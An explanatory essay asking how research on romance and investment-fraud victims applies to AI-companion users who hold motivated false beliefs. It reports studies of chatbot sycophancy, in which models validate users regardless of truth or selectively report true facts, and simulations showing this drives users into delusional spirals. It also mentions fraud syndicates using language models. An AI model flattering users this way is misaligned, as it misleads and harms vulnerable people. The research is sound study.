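# Motivated belief in users of AI companions, and what research on long-con fraud shows about it

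## Long-con fraud, AI companions and motivated belief

In long-con fraud, the offender builds trust over weeks or months, before or while taking the victim's money. The main example is romance fraud, in which the offender feigns love online and then asks for money. Psychologists and criminologists have studied its victims for well over a decade, partly to understand why some still trust the offender even after the police have told them the truth.

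Some users of AI companions present a similar puzzle. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Most such use does no obvious damage, but some people have been harmed by a false belief that the chatbot reinforced and that they helped sustain because they wanted it to be true. They may believe that the chatbot loves them, that they have made a great discovery, or just that they were right in a quarrel. Research on these users is still new, so it is natural to ask how much of the older and larger body of research on fraud victims applies to them.

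### How the frauds run

Carol, a 61-year-old widow, is a composite. The details of her story are made up, but its steps follow the pattern in research on real cases. On a dating site she hears from "Daniel", an engineer working abroad, whose photographs belong to someone else. Within days he writes that he loves her and suggests moving to a private messaging app. They write morning and night for two months. Daniel's phone breaks, and he asks her to send him a new one, which she does. Then a doctor writes that Daniel has had an accident and the hospital wants payment, and Carol pays.

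Up to this point, Carol's story is an ordinary romance fraud of the kind that Buchanan and Whitty (2013) describe in *The online dating romance scam*. The phone is a test, because a victim who grants a small request will soon get a larger one. The doctor makes the offender's story more plausible and gives the offender a new reason to ask for money.

Daniel recovers and mentions that he has made good money from cryptocurrency. He helps Carol open an account on a trading platform. She puts in $500, watches it grow to $620 and withdraws $100 without trouble, so she moves her savings there. When she tries to withdraw them, the platform requires a tax payment, then a fee. She pays both. The site goes offline and Daniel's profile disappears. A police officer tells her that Daniel never existed. Three weeks later, "Daniel" writes again. He confesses that he set out to cheat her, but says he then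 fell in love with her. A firm she has never heard of also offers to recover her money for a fee.

The second half of the story is a romance-baiting investment fraud, in which a feigned friendship or romance leads the victim to a fake investment. Unlike the one in the story, many of these frauds start with a text message apparently sent to a wrong number. They are commonly called "pig butchering", from the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) explains that the name compares the offender's treatment of the victim to fattening a pig before slaughter. Some researchers avoid the phrase because it degrades the victims.

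Several people probably play the part of Daniel. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run these frauds. Most were low-level workers, and most of those workers had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% only made first contact and built trust, working from scripts and under quotas. Once a target trusted them, they had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. In the first few conversations, the workers also collected each target's age, job, family background and investment experience. The team then decided whether the target was worth more time, looking for money and for signs, such as loneliness, that the person would be easy to manipulate.

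### What the frauds cost

Official loss figures are large, but their categories don't match the two frauds well. For 2025, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $929 million in losses from 23,159 complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud, and $7.2 billion from 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud. The romance category also includes callers who pose as a grandchild in trouble, and the cryptocurrency category includes fake investments that involved no friendship or romance. Since the bureau gives each complaint a single crime type, a case like Carol's would be counted in only one category. Losses from romance-baiting are therefore part of the larger figure, with some in the smaller one, and the table doesn't list them separately.

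Separate figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, show that reported losses to romance fraud rose by 22% in 2025, to $1.48 billion (FTC, 2026). The agency's notice prints "million", which must be a slip, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* uses the same agency's data and gives $1.16 billion for the first nine months of the year alone. The notice also gives a loss of $2,020 "per person", which is probably a median. In the third quarter of 2025, the median loss was $2,218, while some 11,200 people lost $398 million in total, an average of about $35,500 each. The average was 16 times the median because a minority of victims lost far more than the rest.

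These figures count only people who complained. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints in the US).

### AI companions and why they flatter

Whether a chatbot is an AI companion depends on how a person uses it. A few companies sell chatbots as friends or lovers, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone confides in it every night.

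Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. The most recent broad survey of American adults comes from Elon University in North Carolina. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on a May 2026 online panel of 1,000 people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Such people make up 27% of US adults who use the internet (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). That definition is generous, since it includes using AI for entertainment and relationship advice (Elon University, *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*). A third of the group, or about 9% of adult internet users, regard the chatbot as a friend (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* asked a different question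 and found that 19% of US adults had at some time chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner, but that figure includes people who tried one only once.

The share is higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Around 93% of the same sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least roughly four in five of the companion users must have had one too. A complete lack of friends therefore cannot explain why most of them use AI companions.

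AI companions tend to be agreeable because of how developers train them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the truth or the user's interest. It can be subtle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. If the chatbot replies that their actions make sense, it contradicts the user's stated opinion but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

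After a language model learns to continue text, developers refine it using human judgements. People compare two answers or press a thumbs-up button, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers people liked more likely. People usually like correct and useful answers, but when they prefer a worse answer, this training makes answers like it more likely. In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than franker ones, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

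Optimisation magnifies a preference of that size, however harmless it may look. Suppose that people choose the flattering answer over the frank one 55 times in 100. A model trained purely to win such comparisons would learn to flatter every time, because flattery is always more likely to win. Developers also use other signals and can train against flattery, so real models tend to flatter rather than always doing so. The tendency was strong in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. They used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts in which readers had voted that the writer was. The models cleared the writer in 51% of them. A forum's vote is only a rough standard of right and wrong, but it is hard to see why an impartial adviser would depart from it so often and always in the user's favour.

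### Motivated belief and what it is not

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because they want it to be true. People enjoy thinking that they are loved, gifted or in the right, whatever follows from it. The wish usually affects how they handle evidence, and seldom creates the belief from nothing. It influences which questions they ask, how hard they look at an awkward fact, and when they decide that they have checked enough. Carol could have run Daniel's photographs through an image search on the first evening, and she might well have suggested it if her sister had told her the same story about a suitor. This double standard is the best outward sign of a motivated belief. Stubbornness is a less reliable sign because it has other causes.

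Ignorance can also explain a victim's trust. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica of a trading platform, including its source code, costs a little over $200. An investor who doesn't know such replicas exist may trust a professional-looking website without any motivated reasoning. When he learns about them, he takes his money out, whereas a motivated believer finds a reason why this platform is different.

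Low intelligence doesn't fully explain it either. A platform that promises 2% a day is promising to double an investor's money every five weeks and multiply it more than a thousandfold in a year. Some people may believe the promise because they can't do that calculation, but that doesn't explain why an accountant who does such calculations for a living never does this one. Older research on education, which is at best a rough proxy for intelligence, is mixed. Buchanan and Whitty cite one study in which less educated people were more vulnerable to consumer fraud and another in which better educated people were more at risk.

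Other people have simply been deceived well. Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week exchanging messages with two people, but one was a language model set up to text like a human. The volunteers trusted the model more than the human partner and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. What the researchers told them is enough to explain why they believed both partners were people, without assuming that they wanted to believe it.

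A clinical delusion is a symptom of illness, a fixed conviction that no evidence shifts. A woman with erotomania, for instance, is certain that a television presenter she has never met is in love with her, and takes his solicitor's letter as a coded reply. Many delusions are terrifying and no one would want to believe them, which is enough to distinguish them from motivated belief. The popular label "AI psychosis" blurs this distinction. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) keeps the label in quotation marks.

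Real cases mix these causes. Daniel's employers deceived Carol with great skill, she did not know that trading sites could be fake, and she also wanted him to exist. It is hard to tell how much such a wish contributes to the belief. On one view it is the main cause, and a user who wanted the truth more would give up the false belief. On the rival view, a machine that agrees with everything would mislead even a perfectly rational user who took its agreement for evidence, and theorists have built formal models to show how. Both views predict that people will go on believing, so we cannot decide between them by looking at cases in which someone did.

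### Three claims and the differences that strain them

To say that research on long-con fraud applies to AI companions is to make three separate claims:

1. The same people are at risk.
2. The same mechanism holds them once they are in.
3. The same remedies work.

Each claim could be true without the others. Lonely people might be common in both groups only because they spend more time on dating sites and with chatbots, which would support the claim about people without showing that the mechanism is the same. A cooling-off period might help in both cases even if the problems had different causes. Two groups with nothing else in common might stay for the same reason, such as having already invested so much.

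The comparison also has to survive some plain differences between a fraudster and a chatbot.

| | Romance fraudster | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Works towards a payment from the first message | Usually has none |
| Who gains | The offender, from the victim's money | The maker, from continued use |
| How it starts | The offender seeks out and screens targets | The user opens the app |
| What the person knows | Takes the lover or friend for real | Often knows that it is a machine |
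| Real benefit | Little that outlasts the discovery | Many users report some |
| How it ends | The money runs out or someone exposes the lie | No set end |

The first row includes the word "usually" because a criminal can give a chatbot a plan. Gressel and colleagues found language models already in wide use inside the compounds. Someone cheated by such a system is a victim of fraud in the ordinary sense, and the comparison is not needed to explain what happened to them.

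Screening matters to the claim that the same people are at risk from long-con fraud and AI companions. If syndicates drop targets who seem poor or wary, a trait common among victims may partly reflect which people offenders prefer to target. Users of AI companions select themselves, without this kind of screening.

What a person can be mistaken about depends on what they already know. Carol was wrong about a fact, and a police officer could correct her in one sentence. A user who knows the chatbot is a program cannot make her mistake. Asked whether AI was a friend, one respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) wrote of trusting it "because he’s completely aware of who I am"; another praised its help but said it was not a relationship. If the first respondent is mistaken, the mistake is about being understood, and no single discovery would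 settle that. People who know it is a machine can still feel used by it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an accompanying poll of US adults in which 22% of those who use language models, for any purpose, said they had felt manipulated.

The benefits of AI companions make it harder to apply remedies for fraud to them. Victims cut off from a fraudster lose an illusion, which is painful, but users cut off from a chatbot may lose advice or comfort that did them good, so a measure that is too blunt does harm of its own. Outsiders can also step in during a fraud because the money has to pass through a bank or an exchange, where someone can delay it or ask a question. They have no similar chance when a person talks to a chatbot until three in the morning.

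## Theories of how a user comes to hold a false belief

Early social psychologists assumed that people sometimes believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that the experiments meant to prove this could also be explained without motivation. For example, a student who credits her good marks to ability and blames her one bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride. But if she has done well in nearly every earlier exam, an unfair exam is a likely reason for the bad mark, and she could reach that conclusion from her record alone. Kunda (1990) recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that some theorists gave up hope of settling the question with such experiments.

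The same difficulty arises with AI companions, because the user's wishes and the chatbot's flattery could each explain a false belief. Each explanation now has a developed theory.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda tried to get past the deadlock by asking how a wish could affect reasoning. She distinguished people with an accuracy goal, who want the right answer, whatever it is, from people with a directional goal, who want a particular answer. Both search their memories, apply rules and weigh evidence, but the first group uses the methods that seem most appropriate and the second uses those most likely to give the answer they want. They don't notice the difference. Carol, the widow in the composite romance fraud, might recall a cousin who met her husband online and forget a news report about fake profiles. Everything she recalls is true, so she feels she has considered the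 matter fairly. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists.

The theory also limits how far a wish can shape belief, because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't, they usually accept the unwelcome conclusion. This matters for fraud and chatbots because in both, someone or something else supplies the case. Carol did not have to invent a reason for Daniel's silence, since a "doctor" wrote to her with one. A chatbot can produce a fluent argument for almost any idea within seconds. If Kunda is right, a fairly weak wish combined with a good supply of arguments could sustain a belief that the wish alone could not.

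Accuracy goals can correct some of this. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgements to other people made fewer hasty errors. In work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, though, this expectation helped only if participants had it before they saw the evidence. A reminder to think critically may therefore do more good before a conversation with a chatbot than after it, although none of these experiments involved chatbots.

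### Why a false belief can be worth keeping

Kunda explains how people reach the conclusions they want, but not why they would want a false one that might cost them their savings. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. A belief in one's own talent, for example, is pleasant to hold and can also help a person persevere with a hard task.

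In this model, a person receives some news, forms a belief and acts on it, and later learns the truth. Someone who denies bad news is happier in the meantime than someone who accepts it, but makes worse decisions and suffers the consequences at the end. Carol had two happy months before she sent any large sum, so on this view her trust had value to her, even though it did her more harm than good overall.

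People can protect such a belief by avoiding information, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. They can also explain away the warnings they receive. Less obviously, they can treat their own actions as evidence, as when a sick man exerts himself to prove that he is well. Carol could have treated her gift of a phone this way, by later telling herself that she would never have sent it to a man she didn't trust.

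Bénabou and Tirole collect evidence that people handle good and bad news differently. In one study, researchers asked students what they expected to earn and what graduates earned on average, then told them the true averages. Students who had underestimated the average raised their own expected earnings by $347 for each $1,000 of error, while those who had overestimated it cut theirs by only $159. In another experiment, people took a short intelligence test and two months later saw some questions that had not been on it. For these questions, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and 9% incorrectly.

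The 1970s critics' objection still partly applies to both results, since confident people might have good reasons for their confidence. Experiments that assign the motive at random provide stronger evidence. In one, a researcher randomly assigned participants to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Participants' forecasts leaned towards the price that suited them, especially when more money was at stake. Random assignment gave the farmers no knowledge that the bakers lacked, so the difference must have come from what each group stood to gain. This is good evidence that wishes can shift beliefs, but it doesn't show how far they can shift a belief as important as "this person loves me".

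### Money, time and effort already spent

The amount at stake often grows as the relationship goes on. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people who have invested a lot in something have more reason to deny bad news about it, and that once they have persuaded themselves, they will invest still more. This would explain the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because of what they have already invested in it.

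*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes the classic experiments on sunk cost. In one, the ticket seller at a university theatre charged people randomly assigned prices for the same season ticket. Over the first five plays, those who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those given a discount of $2 or $7 used about 3.3. Over the last five plays the groups no longer differed significantly, so the effect of the price seems to have worn off.

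Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival began selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When the project was only a proposal, 10 of 60 chose to start it. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success on a scale from 0 to 100. Their estimates averaged 41 when the company had already invested and 34 when it had not. This smaller difference is more relevant to false beliefs, because a person can continue a project while expecting it to fail. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether people raised it to justify continuing.

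Later findings on the sunk cost effect have been less consistent. A meta-analysis of about a hundred results found a moderate average effect, roughly half a standard deviation. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, did not find the standard bias when participants chose whether to invest more in a project. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive".

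Users of AI companions may spend little money on them but a great deal of time and effort, which raises the question of whether past time and effort influence people as past spending does. Older research suggested that time already spent influences people less than money, and *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), a replication with 821 participants, again found a difference between the two in one of its studies. Findings on mental effort had been mixed until Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, ran two experiments, with 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Participants did mental arithmetic to advance imaginary projects that might earn them a dollar. They were more willing to work on a project if they had already solved a problem for it. When the next problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the previous one had been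 hard.

These experiments make it plausible that six months of nightly conversations would be hard to abandon. But the projects lasted seconds, and Bogdanov and colleagues measured people's choices, not their beliefs.

### Cognitive dissonance and the failed prophecy

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers another reason why investment might strengthen belief. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a cause and then sees evidence against it can relieve the discomfort by admitting a terrible mistake or, often more easily, by explaining the evidence away.

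The most famous illustration is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. According to the book, the believers then became more convinced and began seeking converts, though they had previously shunned publicity.

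The researchers' own files, newly unsealed, contradict this. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses them to show that the group had been seeking converts for months before the date, through magazines, letters and talks with local teenagers. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. Riecken, who had joined under false pretences, had also become a spiritual authority within the group. On the night itself, he told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, that his own faith was failing, and begged for help. Laughead replied with a speech that included the line "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory, but Laughead was comforting a man who had asked him for help. Martin wrote the message explaining away the failure only after Riecken came back indoors and announced that his doubts had gone.

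Some scholars of religion have argued that groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that these scholars have mostly studied survivors, since groups that collapse leave less to study. Kelly also cites several later observers who found that failure weakened a group's conviction or its recruiting.

Dissonance theory does not depend on Martin's group, because psychologists have also tested it in the laboratory. But her followers are no longer good evidence that people believe more firmly after a plain refutation. If anything, their case suggests that a clear enough failure can end a belief quite quickly. That gives more hope for victims like Carol than for users whose belief no single discovery could refute.

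### How flattery could mislead a rational user

All these theories place part of the cause in the believer. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user with no wishes could still fall into a delusional spiral, growing steadily more confident of something false over a series of conversations. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who changes his confidence exactly as much as the evidence, as he understands it, justifies.

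Suppose that Tom, an invented user, has written down a formula and wonders whether it is a great discovery. It isn't. Each round of the simulated conversation then has four steps:

1. Tom states an opinion. If he is 60% confident that the formula is a discovery, there is a 60% chance that he says it is.
2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question. Tom doesn't see them.
3. The bot reports one fact. If the reply is impartial, it is one of the two facts, chosen at random. If the reply is sycophantic, it is whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion that Tom has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
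4. Tom revises his confidence, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot has no information about the truth and follows no strategy to convince the user of anything, so any lasting delusion comes from their conversation.

Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence and made each fact only weakly informative, with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away. They tried sycophancy rates from zero to 100% in steps of ten points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. They counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point.

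As long as Tom takes the bot to be impartial, he assumes that a message supporting the discovery has a 0.6 chance of appearing if the discovery is real and a 0.4 chance if it is not. Each supporting message therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the discovery by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each opposing message divides them by 1.5. The total change in the odds depends only on the number of supporting messages minus the number of opposing ones.

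| Net messages for the falsehood | Odds in its favour | Tom's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

A lead of 12 messages for the falsehood therefore takes Tom past 99% confidence in it. With an impartial bot, six messages in ten point to the truth, so the chance that the falsehood ever gets 12 messages ahead is two-thirds to the power of 12, or about 0.8%, however long Tom keeps talking.

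Sycophancy makes the bot's messages depend on Tom's opinion. The more confident he becomes in the false belief, the more often he states it, and the more often the bot supports it. At a sycophancy rate of 50%, once Tom is more than 60% confident of the falsehood, the average message makes him more confident still. Two misleading messages at the start are enough to raise him above 60%, though he may still recover. A rate of 50% is plausible, since Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of between 50% and 70% for leading models in 2025.

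In the simulations, the impartial bot almost never produced the extreme false belief. A sycophancy rate of only 10% raised the risk significantly, and at 100%, half of all conversations produced the belief. The share was no higher than half because a bot that always agrees reinforces true opinions as readily as false ones, and a user who starts at 50% confidence is equally likely to move toward the true belief or the false one.

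Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users, but the sycophantic bot misled more at every rate above zero, so false statements alone do not explain the result.

### Two simulated remedies

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing the bot from making things up reduced the number of users it misled. But the truthful bot could still choose which of its two facts to report, and the risk of being misled still rose with the sycophancy rate. The increase was significant even at a rate of 10%.

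In the model, a bot can reinforce Tom's false belief just by selecting which true facts to tell him. Any one fact has a 40% chance of supporting the belief, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of two facts does. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot can therefore support the belief in 64% of the rounds in which Tom says he holds it. While his confidence is low, he often says the opposite, and he usually ends up believing the truth. Once his confidence passes about 71%, which takes three more messages for the belief than against it, most of the true facts he hears support the false belief.

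The other remedy is to warn the user. In the simulations, an informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so he estimates the rate from its replies while also working out the truth about his formula. These users fell into extreme false beliefs much less often. Sycophancy still raised the risk significantly at rates from 10% to 50%, but the risk declined from 60% upwards because users could detect flattery that frequent. A user who detects it stops learning from the bot, and his confidence in the formula stays near its original 50%.

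Chandra and colleagues then combined the two remedies, pairing a truthful bot with an informed user. The risk stayed below that of uninformed users but was significantly above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% or more. The truthful bot misled informed users more than the bot that could lie did. The researchers suggest this is because true but selective statements leave fewer statistical traces than made-up ones.

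The title of their paper makes the result sound worse for rational people than it is. If the informed user starts at even odds and understands how the bot works, a general rule of probability limits him to wrongly reaching 99% confidence in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates he considered possible. Otherwise, he would be right less than 99% of the time when he was 99% confident. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, but add that a small increase could still harm a great many people when a billion use the technology.

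The large effects all involve the uninformed user, who mistakes a flatterer for a neutral adviser but reasons perfectly from that assumption. He is rational only in this narrow sense. He also has no one else to ask, whereas a real Tom could show his formula to a physicist. The model is still a strong argument against blaming users for careless thinking, since a person could make this one mistake innocently and get everything else right. But it doesn't explain why someone would keep making the mistake for months. One possible explanation is that they don't want to find out.

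### What the user's wishes add

A further calculation, which is not part of the published model, illustrates how a wish could distort a user's beliefs without any flattery. Suppose the bot is impartial, but Tom wants his formula to be a discovery, so he gives welcome messages their full weight and discounts unwelcome ones.

On average, four of every ten messages will support the discovery and six will count against it. If Tom weighed them equally, he would move two steps towards the truth. If he gives the unwelcome ones two-thirds of their proper weight, the six count as four and his belief doesn't change. Below two-thirds, he drifts towards the falsehood. At one-half, the six count as three, so he moves one step in the wrong direction for every ten messages and is more than 99% confident in the discovery after about 120.

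The students who revised their expected earnings by $347 after good news and $159 after bad news gave the bad news about 46% of the weight of the good. This suggests that ordinary people can fall below the two-thirds threshold. But the figure should not be used directly in the model, because the response to bad news was only weakly significant and a salary forecast is very different from a delusion.

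Wishes and flattery can together produce a false belief that neither would produce alone. Suppose that Tom gives unwelcome messages 80% of their weight. If the chatbot is impartial and 40% of its messages support the discovery, he still drifts towards the truth. If mild flattery raises that share to 50%, he drifts towards the falsehood, whereas a user without wishes would on average stay where he was. Tom's drift depends on both the flattery and the wish, so it would make no sense to ask which one caused his belief.

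A wish can affect what Tom says as well as how he weighs the reply. He might weigh every message correctly but always tell the bot that he has made a discovery, even when he doubts it. If the bot were fully sycophantic but truthful, 64% of its messages would support him from the first round, and his confidence would pass 99% after about 43 messages. For an equally rational user who voiced his doubts as often as he felt them, only 40% of the messages would be supportive at the start.

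### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Researchers could test for motivated belief by warning users about flattery and varying how blatant it is. A rational user who knows the chatbot may flatter them should become harder to mislead when the flattery is constant. If warned users believe a blatant flatterer as readily as a subtle one, something other than inference is sustaining the belief. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who continued to spiral even after they suspected their chatbots were flattering them. That fits motivated belief, but both cases became known because they went badly, and we don't hear about users who grew suspicious and stopped. In experiments with real users, some participants noticed the flattery and didn't mind it, which is hard to explain if they wanted only the truth.

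A sharper test would use impartial chatbots. Truthfulness alone is not enough, because a truthful bot can mislead users by selecting its facts, whether or not they want to believe the falsehood. With an impartial bot, rational users would almost never become certain of the falsehood, while users who discounted bad news heavily enough still would. Records of existing conversations can't provide this test, because the bots in them were far from impartial. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that these bots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief.

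Frightening delusions offer another test of whether wishes lead users to false beliefs. The simulated bot supports whatever the user says, so it would confirm a fear of cancer as readily as a hope of genius. If frightening delusions are as common as flattering ones, relative to how often users raise each subject, wishes would explain little. The test is imperfect because a frightening belief can also be appealing; for example, a man who thinks the secret services are following him may also think he is important.

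Intelligence and education might also help people maintain beliefs they want to hold. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people who scored well on tests of careful reasoning were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions but more prone to them on politically charged ones. If users were simply misunderstanding chatbots, those who knew how developers train chatbots should be much less prone to false beliefs about them, even beliefs they cherished.

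The most direct test might be to see who turns down a second opinion. In the experiments on intelligence and attractiveness that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people who had come to expect a low rank were willing to pay not to learn it. A researcher could offer Tom a free hour with a physicist. If he had merely trusted the wrong source, he would have every reason to accept, because more evidence could only help him. If he wanted above all to keep his discovery, he might make an excuse to decline.

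## Surveys and records of who is defrauded

If wishes help to sustain false beliefs, people with stronger wishes should fall for fraud more often. A woman who is lonely, or who has always expected to meet a perfect partner, presumably has more reason to want Daniel to exist than a contented woman does. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly by giving the same questionnaires to victims and non-victims. A few have used records that investigators took from the offenders.

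A weakness of most of the questionnaires is that victims fill them in after the fraud. If victims are lonelier than other people, their loneliness may have helped the offender, or the offender may have caused it.

### Romantic beliefs and romance fraud

Buchanan and Whitty ran two surveys in 2011. For the first, a matchmaking company emailed more than 250,000 members of its British sites, and 853 people completed the questionnaire. Among those who had used a dating site, 137 said they had fallen for a romance fraudster and 697 said they had not. Only about 20 had lost money, so Buchanan and Whitty also surveyed 397 users of a volunteer-run support site for victims, most of them American. They analysed responses from 367 of these users, of whom 325 had fallen for a fraudster and 211 had lost money.

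The researchers expected victims to be lonelier than other daters, more outgoing, more agreeable, less anxious, keener on excitement and more romantic. In both surveys, only the last prediction held. When they separately analysed the reliable parts of the questionnaire on romantic beliefs, only idealisation, the belief that a true partner and the relationship with them will be nearly perfect, distinguished victims from the rest. One of its three items reads "The person I love will make a perfect romantic partner".

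Buchanan and Whitty consider the effect of idealisation too small to be much practical use. Their models explained only about 3% to 7% of the variance in who fell for a fraudster. Each extra point of idealisation raised the odds by 11% in the first survey and 25% in the second, and they cite a suggested minimum increase of 100% for an effect to matter in practice. But one point is a small difference on this scale, since people typically score about four points above or below the average. Someone four points above the average would have roughly 1.5 times the odds of someone with an average score in the first survey, and 2.5 times in the second.

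The first of these figures is more reliable, because the support site had only 42 non-victims for comparison and they scored unusually low on idealisation, at 8.1 compared with 10.0 for non-victims in the first survey. Victims scored between 11 and 12 in both. The overall risk in the first survey was 16%. Odds of 1.5 times the average would raise that to about 23%, so most people who idealised love had not become victims.

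It seems unlikely that the fraud made its victims more romantic. Buchanan and Whitty point out that if it had, the beliefs of the people it hurt most should have changed most, but romantic beliefs were unrelated to how much victims had lost or how distressed they were. In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, Whitty (2019) asked 261 people to tell genuine dating profiles from fraudulent ones, and those with weaker romantic beliefs did better.

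These results fit the theory of motivated belief, but people's expectations could also explain them. The questionnaire measures what people expect of love, not how badly they want it. Someone who sincerely expects a perfect partner will find nothing odd in Daniel's flawless devotion, and that expectation alone could mislead them. A woman who longs for company but expects any husband to bring trouble as well as happiness would get a low score.

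### Impulsivity, trust and education

In *Do You Love Me?*, Whitty (2016) used a British online panel to compare 200 victims of romance fraud with 10,723 people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud, meaning one that offenders send to many people by post, telephone or internet. The victims scored higher on urgency (a tendency to act rashly when emotions run high) and sensation seeking, which are both kinds of impulsivity. They were also more trusting and better educated, and 63% were between 35 and 54. Neither greed nor how much people thought they knew about cybersecurity made a significant difference.

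Victims also scored higher on "addictive disposition". Whitty suggests that such people find it hard to pull away once the story has drawn them in, and has elsewhere compared victims to gamblers who see each stage of the fraud as a near win. This is a plausible account of why Carol kept paying fees to the trading platform. But the questionnaire measures a general disposition, and nobody tested whether victims with high scores stayed in the fraud longer.

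Trust in others distinguished the victims, although the paper's abstract describes them as "more trustworthy", a trait that made no significant difference. The abstract also describes victims as mostly women. Women made up 60% of the victims but 63% of the whole panel, according to *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood* (Whitty, 2019), which describes the same survey. Any extra risk for women therefore appears only after adjusting for their other characteristics.

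Whitty's set of traits predicted victims somewhat better than the earlier models did, but much of the gap between her 35% of variance explained and the earlier 3% comes from the choice of statistic. Buchanan and Whitty used a measure that can't reach 100%, and its maximum is especially low when victims are rare. With 200 victims among 10,923 people, the maximum is about 17%. Whitty's measure divides the older one by its maximum. On the older measure her model would score about 6%, while on hers the two earlier surveys would score roughly 5% and 14%.

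Whitty had predicted that victims would be kinder than other people, because so many romance frauds begin with a request for help, but they scored lower on kindness. The questionnaire items include helping a neighbour in the last month and phoning friends who are ill. Offenders often cut victims off from their friends, and Whitty notes that victims find it hard to rebuild those friendships. Victims might therefore score low because they have few friends left to phone.

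Findings on education conflict. Zhang and Ye (2022), in *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, compared 504 people who had reported an online fraud to the police in the Chinese province of Zhejiang with 523 who had gone to the police about something else. As in Britain, the victims were more impulsive and more trusting. But 32% of the victims had no schooling beyond junior high school, compared with 16% of the others, and the victims were on average more than seven years younger. The Chinese sample covered online fraud of every kind, and different frauds reach different people. Whitty suggests that educated people may use dating sites more, or may be too confident that they would recognise a fraud.

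The findings on impulsivity are also mixed. In the British panel, victims of online fraud in general scored high on urgency but were more likely than non-victims to think before acting. In Whitty's experiment with dating profiles, more impulsive participants were better at spotting the fakes. Perhaps urgency matters most when someone posing as a doctor demands payment by the evening. Carol had two months to think before that demand, but nearly all her information came from Daniel.

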